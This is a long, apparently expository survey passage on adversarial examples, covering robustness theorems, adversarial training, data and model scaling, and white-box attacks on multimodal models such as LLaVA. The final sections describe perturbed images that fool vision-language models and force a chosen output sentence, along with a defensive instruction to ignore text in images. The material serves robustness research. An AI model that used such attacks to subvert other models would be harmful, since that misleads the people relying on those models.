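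Adversarial examples are avoidable on the two spheres because, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes, the classes are perfectly separable. A rule that checks whether an input's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 makes no mistakes, and an attacker has to move a point by 0.15 to change its answer. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem applies only to classifiers with some error, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as proving that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. But a very small error rate is enough. In 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier misclassifies one in a million points of the inner sphere, half of that sphere's points lie within about 0.086 of an error.

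A robust classifier can also be learned from examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the fact that random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is at least about 1.64 from nearly every other point. Counting the training points within slightly more than 1.41 of a new input therefore separates the classes almost perfectly, even under attack. The paper adds that standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on this data in high dimensions. Since the data allow a robust classifier, the obstacle is what those networks learn.

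### A theorem about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images. With n pixel values between 0 and 1, an image is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- the probability density of class c never exceeds some number U_c, so the class isn't packed into a tiny region;
- the classifier gives a label to every point in the cube;
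- it gives the label c to at most half of the cube.

A random image from class c is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U_c is 10. For ε = 1, the formula gives at least 93%. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each value by 4.6 brightness steps, and over a 224×224 photograph it shifts each value by less than one step. If photographs were spread out like this, no amount of training could prevent adversarial examples.

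However, the theorem guarantees that the prediction changes, which need not be a mistake. In the example, the ten classes fill the cube and touch one another. A perfect classifier would change its label exactly where the true class changes, so the altered images would belong to another class.

### Which definition and which norm?

Write f(x) for the classifier's label and c(x) for the correct one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare three definitions of an adversarial example x′ made from an image x:

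| Definition | Condition | Possible for a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Yes |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes |

If the classifier is right about x and the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, the three definitions agree. Shafahi and colleagues require only that the new label differ from the original class, so their theorem covers perfect classifiers but may treat inputs as adversarial when their correct label has changed. Theorems that use the error region avoid this problem but apply only to classifiers that make mistakes.

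The choice of norm matters as much. A classifier could look at only one pixel and give one label if it is darker than 0.5 and another if it is lighter. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the label only when that pixel is within 0.031 of 0.5. If images are evenly spread, this is true of about 6% of them, however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is very weak for L∞ attacks on the cube, and that examples of this kind leave little room to improve it. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can always change the label, but may have to shift that one pixel by up to half its range. The L2 guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the change is faint everywhere.

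### Are photographs spread out enough?

The condition on density is the hardest to defend. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so photographs fill very little of the cube. If they lay exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions, U_c would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding slight noise to each image to give the surface some volume. They also point out that a classifier that can answer "don't know" could avoid the theorem's conclusion, although an attacker could still push images into that category.

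Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of image size by copying each MNIST pixel into a square block b pixels wide. They proved that, for the best possible classifier, this multiplies the L2 length of a successful attack by exactly b, so the change per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks behaved roughly this way, but undefended ones became much easier to fool, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. Even with adversarial training, networks for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values per image) were far more vulnerable than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same size (3,136 values). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

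Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how little space real classes occupy. They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. For food photographs 32 pixels wide, λ averaged 0.82, which gives a volume of about 10^(−1,094). At 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.27. With λ at 0.82, the theorem gives no guarantee until the attacker changes each value by about half the full brightness range.

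These volumes are rough estimates, because they are based on only 500 photographs per food class, each turned into at least 60 by rotating, cropping and filtering. A wider variety of photographs would need a larger box. But for the theorem to imply anything about changes of 8/255, λ would have to be below about 0.003, and sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Small volumes don't prove that a robust classifier exists either. A 2023 proof by Pal, Sulam and Vidal shows that robustness requires at least one class to be confined to a small volume, but is guaranteed only if the classes are also well separated. For food, the box around the whole dataset had a λ of 0.65, so most of the confinement is common to all the photographs and is little evidence of how far apart the classes are.

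### Measuring concentration directly

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, took a more direct approach. Instead of assuming a distribution, they searched real image collections for an error region that an attacker would find hard to reach. For L∞ attacks, they did this as follows:

1. Find the images that have many close neighbours.
2. Group these images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
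3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the boxes until it contains a chosen share of the images.
4. Count how many images lie inside the region or within the perturbation budget of it.

On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.9% of test images that grew to only 18.1% when they added everything within 8/255. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that is 94% accurate and has a robust accuracy of 82%. They also matched the size of the region approximately to the ordinary error rate of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues:

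| Images and budget | Error region, before and after expansion | Trained network's errors, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.4% → 8.3% | 1.2% → 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.2% → 29.2% | 12.7% → 53.0% |

On MNIST, the trained network is close to the best that the search found. On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most about half of the errors under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. They acknowledge that their regions are only sets of points, and that training a network whose mistakes fall in such a region might be very difficult or impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 network to a robust accuracy of 74%, which shows that part of the gap was due to training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning,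 the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself either.

Human vision is another apparent counterexample, and good evidence that photographs allow more robustness than ordinary networks have. A theorem about all classifiers also covers people who sort photographs into classes, yet people made few errors in the experiments described earlier, even when pixels changed by 16 brightness steps. Those experiments don't measure how people would do against the worst possible perturbation, because the perturbations targeted networks and nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. The comparison is also unequal because people can say that a picture shows nothing.

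### Larger photographs in practice

Although real photographs violate the theorem's assumptions, larger ones are still easier to attack, and this holds for defended networks as well as the undefended ones described earlier. At each image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues picked the most robust of their 16 networks and measured the change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. In root-mean-square brightness steps, the results were:

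| Images | 64 pixels wide | 400 pixels wide | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 times |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 times |
| AI-generated pictures, sorted by generator | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.8 times |

The change per value fell in every case, but by less than a factor of 6.25, so the total L2 length of a successful attack increased. On a sphere with a fixed error rate, that length would have stayed the same. Pixel copying doesn't describe these networks either, since under it the change per value need not fall at all.

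The study also proves that, for bounded densities, a targeted attack, which forces a chosen wrong label, needs hardly more change than an untargeted attack, which forces any wrong label, once images are large enough and if every label keeps a fixed share of the cube. In the experiments, a targeted attack on food photographs needed 1.9 times the untargeted change at 64 pixels and 1.6 times at 400. For the AI-generated pictures, the ratio fell from 1.9 at 64 pixels to 1.5 at 128, then rose to 2.0 at 400. The team's measurements contradict the proof's density assumption, so the proof can't explain the trend in the food results.

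### Errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied noisy copies of a single photograph because the distribution of those copies is known exactly, whereas the distribution of photographs in general is unknown.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance D from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value moves the image in all directions at once, but only the part pointing straight at the boundary matters. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, then

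D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and 1% of copies misclassified, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as much.

Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The main exception was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.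 An attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the prediction for one label doesn't give the distance to the nearest error with any label.

A theorem supports part of this without assuming a flat boundary. For any classifier that mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the most robust one possible for a given μ. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the evidence about the clean photograph comes from the experiments.

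The formula also implies that robustness requires a very low error rate on noisy images. To keep the nearest error at a distance of 1 from an image, a classifier with a flat boundary could mislabel only about one in 10²³ copies of that image with added noise of σ = 0.1, a rate too low to confirm by random testing.

A single flat boundary would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found errors that were very close to images but that random noise almost never reached. This is simpler than the small, dense pockets they proposed. If the boundary's distance from an image equals the length of the average perturbation for AlexNet, noise of that length has practically no chance of crossing it, even though everything beyond it is an error. When Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error found by noise and an error found by PGD, both errors lay in the same connected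 region, with a nearly straight edge. Some of their other slices were more complicated, and a slice shows only two of thousands of directions.

Resistance to noise and resistance to attack don't always go together. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise, and Ford and colleagues say its boundary violates their assumption that it is linear. Published defences that had only masked their gradients also showed no improvement under noise, so testing under noise is an easy extra check on a claimed defence.

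The remaining puzzle is why networks misclassify noisy images at all. Training on noisy images didn't eliminate these errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

Other theorems concern networks with random weights, as they have before training. The proofs fix one input and draw the network at random, so they need no assumption about how photographs are distributed. Because the network has learned nothing, there is no correct label, and an "adversarial example" is just a nearby input that changes the sign of a two-class output.

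The first results covered fully connected networks. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), Daniely and Shacham proved that adversarial examples exist in random ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, if the depth is fixed and each layer is narrower than the one before. Later papers weakened the condition on width and then removed it. The perturbation needed is about ‖x‖/√d for an input x with d values, up to logarithmic factors. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that would be roughly 1/388 of the image's norm.

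Daniely extended the results to convolutional networks. The argument is easiest to follow when each unit's function is odd, meaning that reversing its input reverses its output:

1. The weights of the first layer are as likely to point in one direction as in any other, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights.
2. The fixed input therefore behaves like a random point among all its rotated versions.
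3. Because the network is odd, reversing an input reverses the answer, so each answer covers half of those versions.
4. By concentration of measure, almost every version lies close to the half with the other answer.

The later layers can have any weights independent of the first layer. For ReLU networks, the proof requires every layer to be random and the depth to stay fixed. It shows that an adversarial example exists but not how to find it.

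In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step finds an adversarial example at essentially the smallest possible distance. Their reasoning resembles the linear explanation. The network's output is at most some constant a, its gradient has a length of at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3. Moving that distance against the gradient lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3), or 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The proof requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too quickly, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU.

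Both convolutional results also fit ordinary pictures poorly. In Daniely's bound, d is the number of values at each position of the input, and a colour photograph has only three per pixel. Daniely and Mehalel require the number of values per position to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. The results would fit better if the first layer treated each separate patch of the picture as a single position.

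The word "most" in their title refers to random draws of the weights, not to networks in use. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, which breaks the independence the proofs use. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found a similar rule for untrained networks and showed that strong adversarial training could remove the effect of image size. Daniely cites proofs for trained networks with two layers, but these theorems do not cover deeper trained networks.

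### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, focus on the set of inputs that a network accepts as members of a class, rather than on the dimensions of the data. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10, it consists of every image that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if the set of "cat" images extends in most of the available directions, every picture of a dog will be close to it.

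To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is the same in all of them.

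For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. For CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, it was over 135,000, and about the same when the caption was a meaningless string of letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

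Their account predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, though the most robust network still had a ratio of about 250. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for horse, dog and deer had ratios between 80 and 140, and people could recognise the animals. Samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 43% looked like noise.

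The two measurements are less independent than they seem. The search starts from random noise, which varies almost equally in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a small change and the samples are still mostly noise, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high ratio. The comparison with people is also uneven because it sets everything the network accepts as a cat against existing photographs, although people would accept many other images as cats, including drawings and noisy photographs.

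The same paper also uses a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid, and calculates how far a random image is from it. As the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows in a CIFAR-10 image, so high dimension alone does not bring the set close enough in this model.

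None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce these dimensions, so the correlation can't show whether high dimension causes the weakness or adversarial training changes both. Salvatore and colleagues propose that other training methods could lower the dimensions directly, which would test the causal claim.

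## Do training against attacks, more data and larger models remove them?

Most of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared get their robustness from adversarial training. It has held up better than any other defence against small perturbations. Since 2017 researchers have improved it mainly by using more training images and larger networks.

### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described the aim of adversarial training as two nested searches:

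min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over images. The inner search is for the perturbation r that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer search is for parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the label the network gives it.

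For CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation of up to 8/255 to each.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run seven steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered images would change with each parameter.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, discard the altered images and take the next batch.

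Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

Generating the attacks makes training slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Small networks may also fail to learn at all. Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although networks of the same design could learn to classify unaltered images accurately when trained without attacks.

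### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, now lists a version of it at 44.04% accuracy under attack. The leaderboard tests every network with AutoAttack. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, also invites adaptive attacks so that designers don't tune their defences only to AutoAttack.

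| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, first on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | First on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, a modified copy of that network, seemed to do better, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack on the added component cut this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse first because it uses the uncorrected figure.

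Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% robust accuracy, slightly above the leaderboard's best, and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images. They tested the network only with AutoAttack, and it is not on the leaderboard.

The ImageNet leaderboard uses half the budget, 4/255. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a convolutional network reached 56.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.30% without an attack. Adding a second training signal from an image-generating diffusion model raised both figures by about two percentage points.

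These are large improvements, but adversarial examples have not disappeared. The leading CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies 26.3% of attacked images, compared with 6.3% before any attack, so the attack raises its error rate by 20 percentage points. Some of these errors are on attacked images that no longer fit their original label. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 727 such images from the 10,000, the network's accuracy on attacked images rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

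### Attacks the network did not train against

Networks can learn to resist the attack used in training without becoming robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at larger perturbation budgets, the networks learned to recognise the narrow range of perturbations it produces and had no robustness against PGD. FGSM training can work at small budgets, where FGSM's single gradient step finds almost the same perturbation as PGD's many steps.

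A network can also overfit to its training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a test in which a ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached its highest robust accuracy on new images just after a scheduled cut in the size of its parameter updates at round 100. Further training lowered that accuracy substantially. Researchers therefore often keep the parameters from the best round or train on more images.

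Robustness within one budget also does not imply robustness beyond it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit. Changing the norm causes a similar problem. The common L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its range, about 16 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. A network trained only against faint changes spread over the picture has not been trained against such a large change to a single value.

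*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that leading CIFAR-10 networks scored 23.5 percentage points lower against the worst type of attack than on average across several types. It also cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues of 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. A large enough change to the input would defeat any classifier, so the significance of a worst-case result depends on how strong the strongest attack was.

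### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a problem in which this cost is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- one reliable feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise;
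- d weak features, each with an average of ηy and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. One weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 is typically 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that average to 0.03 on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is too small to turn +1 into −1.

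No classifier can do well on both measures. The reliable feature is wrong and the weak ones are right in 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of that 5%. But the attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look exactly like members of that 5% from the opposite class. The classifier then follows the weak features again and is wrong at least four-fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%.

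More data would not help, since the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the problem itself. But the conflict disappears if the reliable feature is always right. Photographs may be closer to that case, since people classify them well without relying on faint patterns. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

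Robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered real images, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where a figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design was available, the gap averaged 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (both at 8/255), and 8.5 on ImageNet (at 4/255).

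These averages include many old networks. On RobustBench, the ordinary network has an accuracy of 94.78%, while a robust network of the same design has 93.69%, and 63.89% under attack. The robust network also trained on ten million generated images, which might have helped the ordinary one too, so the gap of about one point may understate the accuracy lost to robust training. Still, accuracy with and without attacks have both risen since 2017, so much of the original loss came from the training methods and data of the time.

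Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

### Why robustness may need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their main problem is to classify points in d dimensions from two classes, centred at θ and −θ, with independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate.

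To see why, let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, then averages all the training examples to get its weights. The attacker may change each value by 0.5.

| Training examples | Average lead of the correct class | Standard deviation of the lead | Loss of lead under attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
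|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 7,500 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. The effects of that noise largely cancel out on a new input, but an attacker can shift every input value against the sign of its weight, so the effects add up. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough for the classifier to withstand the attack.

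Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this gap in their problem. When the noise grows as the fourth root of d, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows as ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The result depends on the Gaussian noise. In the paper's other problem, every value is +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value back to +1 or −1 before classification removes the attack, and one example is then enough. MNIST digits resemble this problem. The theorem therefore gives a reason photographs might need more data, but it doesn't predict how much.

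Wu and colleagues' experiments fit that prediction. They used different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones to train a vision transformer against attacks. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images only and 73.8% when generated images made up 90% of the mixture. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so a large part of the benefit came from learning the task better overall. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data even without adversarial training.

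### Why robustness may need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related result about network size. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d values. Under their assumptions, its Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply its output can change, must be at least about

√(nd/p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit n examples of d values each, but the network's Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, √d is about 55 and nd is about 154 million.

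The proof assumes that the labels are partly random and that the network fits them so closely that it must have memorised some of the noise. It also assumes that the inputs come from distributions with strong concentration of measure, such as Gaussian ones, and that the parameters stay within a reasonable range and affect the output smoothly. Photographs may not meet the condition on inputs, and if they vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, fewer parameters might be enough.

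The law sets a minimum size for a robust network, but a network above that size may still not be robust. A large Lipschitz constant also does not prove that adversarial examples exist near real images, as the early bounds for AlexNet showed. The law has little bearing on networks that see most of their training images only once, because they have little chance to memorise noisy labels. The scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues used such networks.

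### What happens as training grows?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect generated images, becomes

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, E implies a ceiling of about 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

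The formula indicated that the previous record network was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same total computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

The long-range forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues is much less certain. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations. Their record network took just over 10²¹, so the forecast is for almost a billion times more computation than anything they trained. They point out that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, which agrees with the ceiling. But that figure comes from three members of their own team, who saw only the images that had fooled the network and were counted as correct on all the others. The attack would also produce different images if it targeted a different network.

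Wu and colleagues' results show similarly slow gains. After 2,000 rounds of training, a vision transformer reached 71.3% and a larger version reached 72.2%. The larger version reached 75.0% after 10,000 rounds.

Larger models can take less computation to defend relative to their size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it took to reduce an attack's success rate below 10% on language models trained to detect spam. The computation grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.6, so doubling the size raised it by about half. When training used a weaker attack that chose random words or word fragments, no model reached the target. The attacks replace or add text, so the exponent may not apply to small changes in images.

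Even without adversarial training, more data and larger models also help against some visible changes to images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on pictures with coloured masks, pasted objects, noise and changes of style. Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' average success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two effects overlap. If the trend for data continued, the success rate would reach zero only at around 4 × 10¹⁷ images.

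The attacks did not limit the size of the change or use the models' gradients, so the study cannot show whether a model trained on billions of ordinary pictures resists a white-box attack at 8/255.

### Models that handle pictures and text

White-box tests have found the same weakness in large multimodal models that answer questions about pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the open model LLaVA-v1.5 under attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

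| Version | Adversarial training | Correct answers about attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 0% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image-reading part only, at 2/255 | 23% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image-reading part and instruction training, at 8/255 | 61% |

The ordinary version was trained on a very large collection of pictures and text, but this gave it no measurable protection. The most robust version still failed on 39% of the questions under attack, though it would have failed on some of those without an attack.

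In another test, the attacker tried to make the models identify a football as a cube. The perturbation that worked on the ordinary version looked like noise and left the ball round. The attack on the most robust version succeeded only by making the ball look like a cube, so "round" may no longer have been the correct answer.

Longer reasoning before an answer might let a model notice that something is wrong. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-v, a reasoning model that accepts pictures, using photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. According to McDonald and colleagues, the photographs fooled o1-v 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. The extra computation therefore prevented only about one in seven errors, even though the attack had not targeted o1-v.

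McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can already extract reliable information from the altered picture. They tested this on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model, using the same altered photographs. More reasoning helped the original model little, but it helped significantly after they adversarially trained the part that processes images. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model mentioned the snout four times, but concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly. The retrained model noted the snout 28 times.

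White-box attacks at 16/255 gave a similar result. The attacker tried to make a model end its description of a baseball photograph with a chosen sentence, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. For the most robust version of LLaVA, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, so the chosen sentence became much less likely. The instruction made almost no difference to the middle version, and the attack on the ordinary version succeeded despite it. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap for the most robust version was far larger than the variation between runs.

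These tests cover one commercial model and several open ones, all from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 misread slightly altered pictures. A lack of published failures for a model with secret parameters isn't evidence that it is robust, because outsiders can't run white-box attacks on it, and pictures made to fool another model may fail simply because they transfer poorly.
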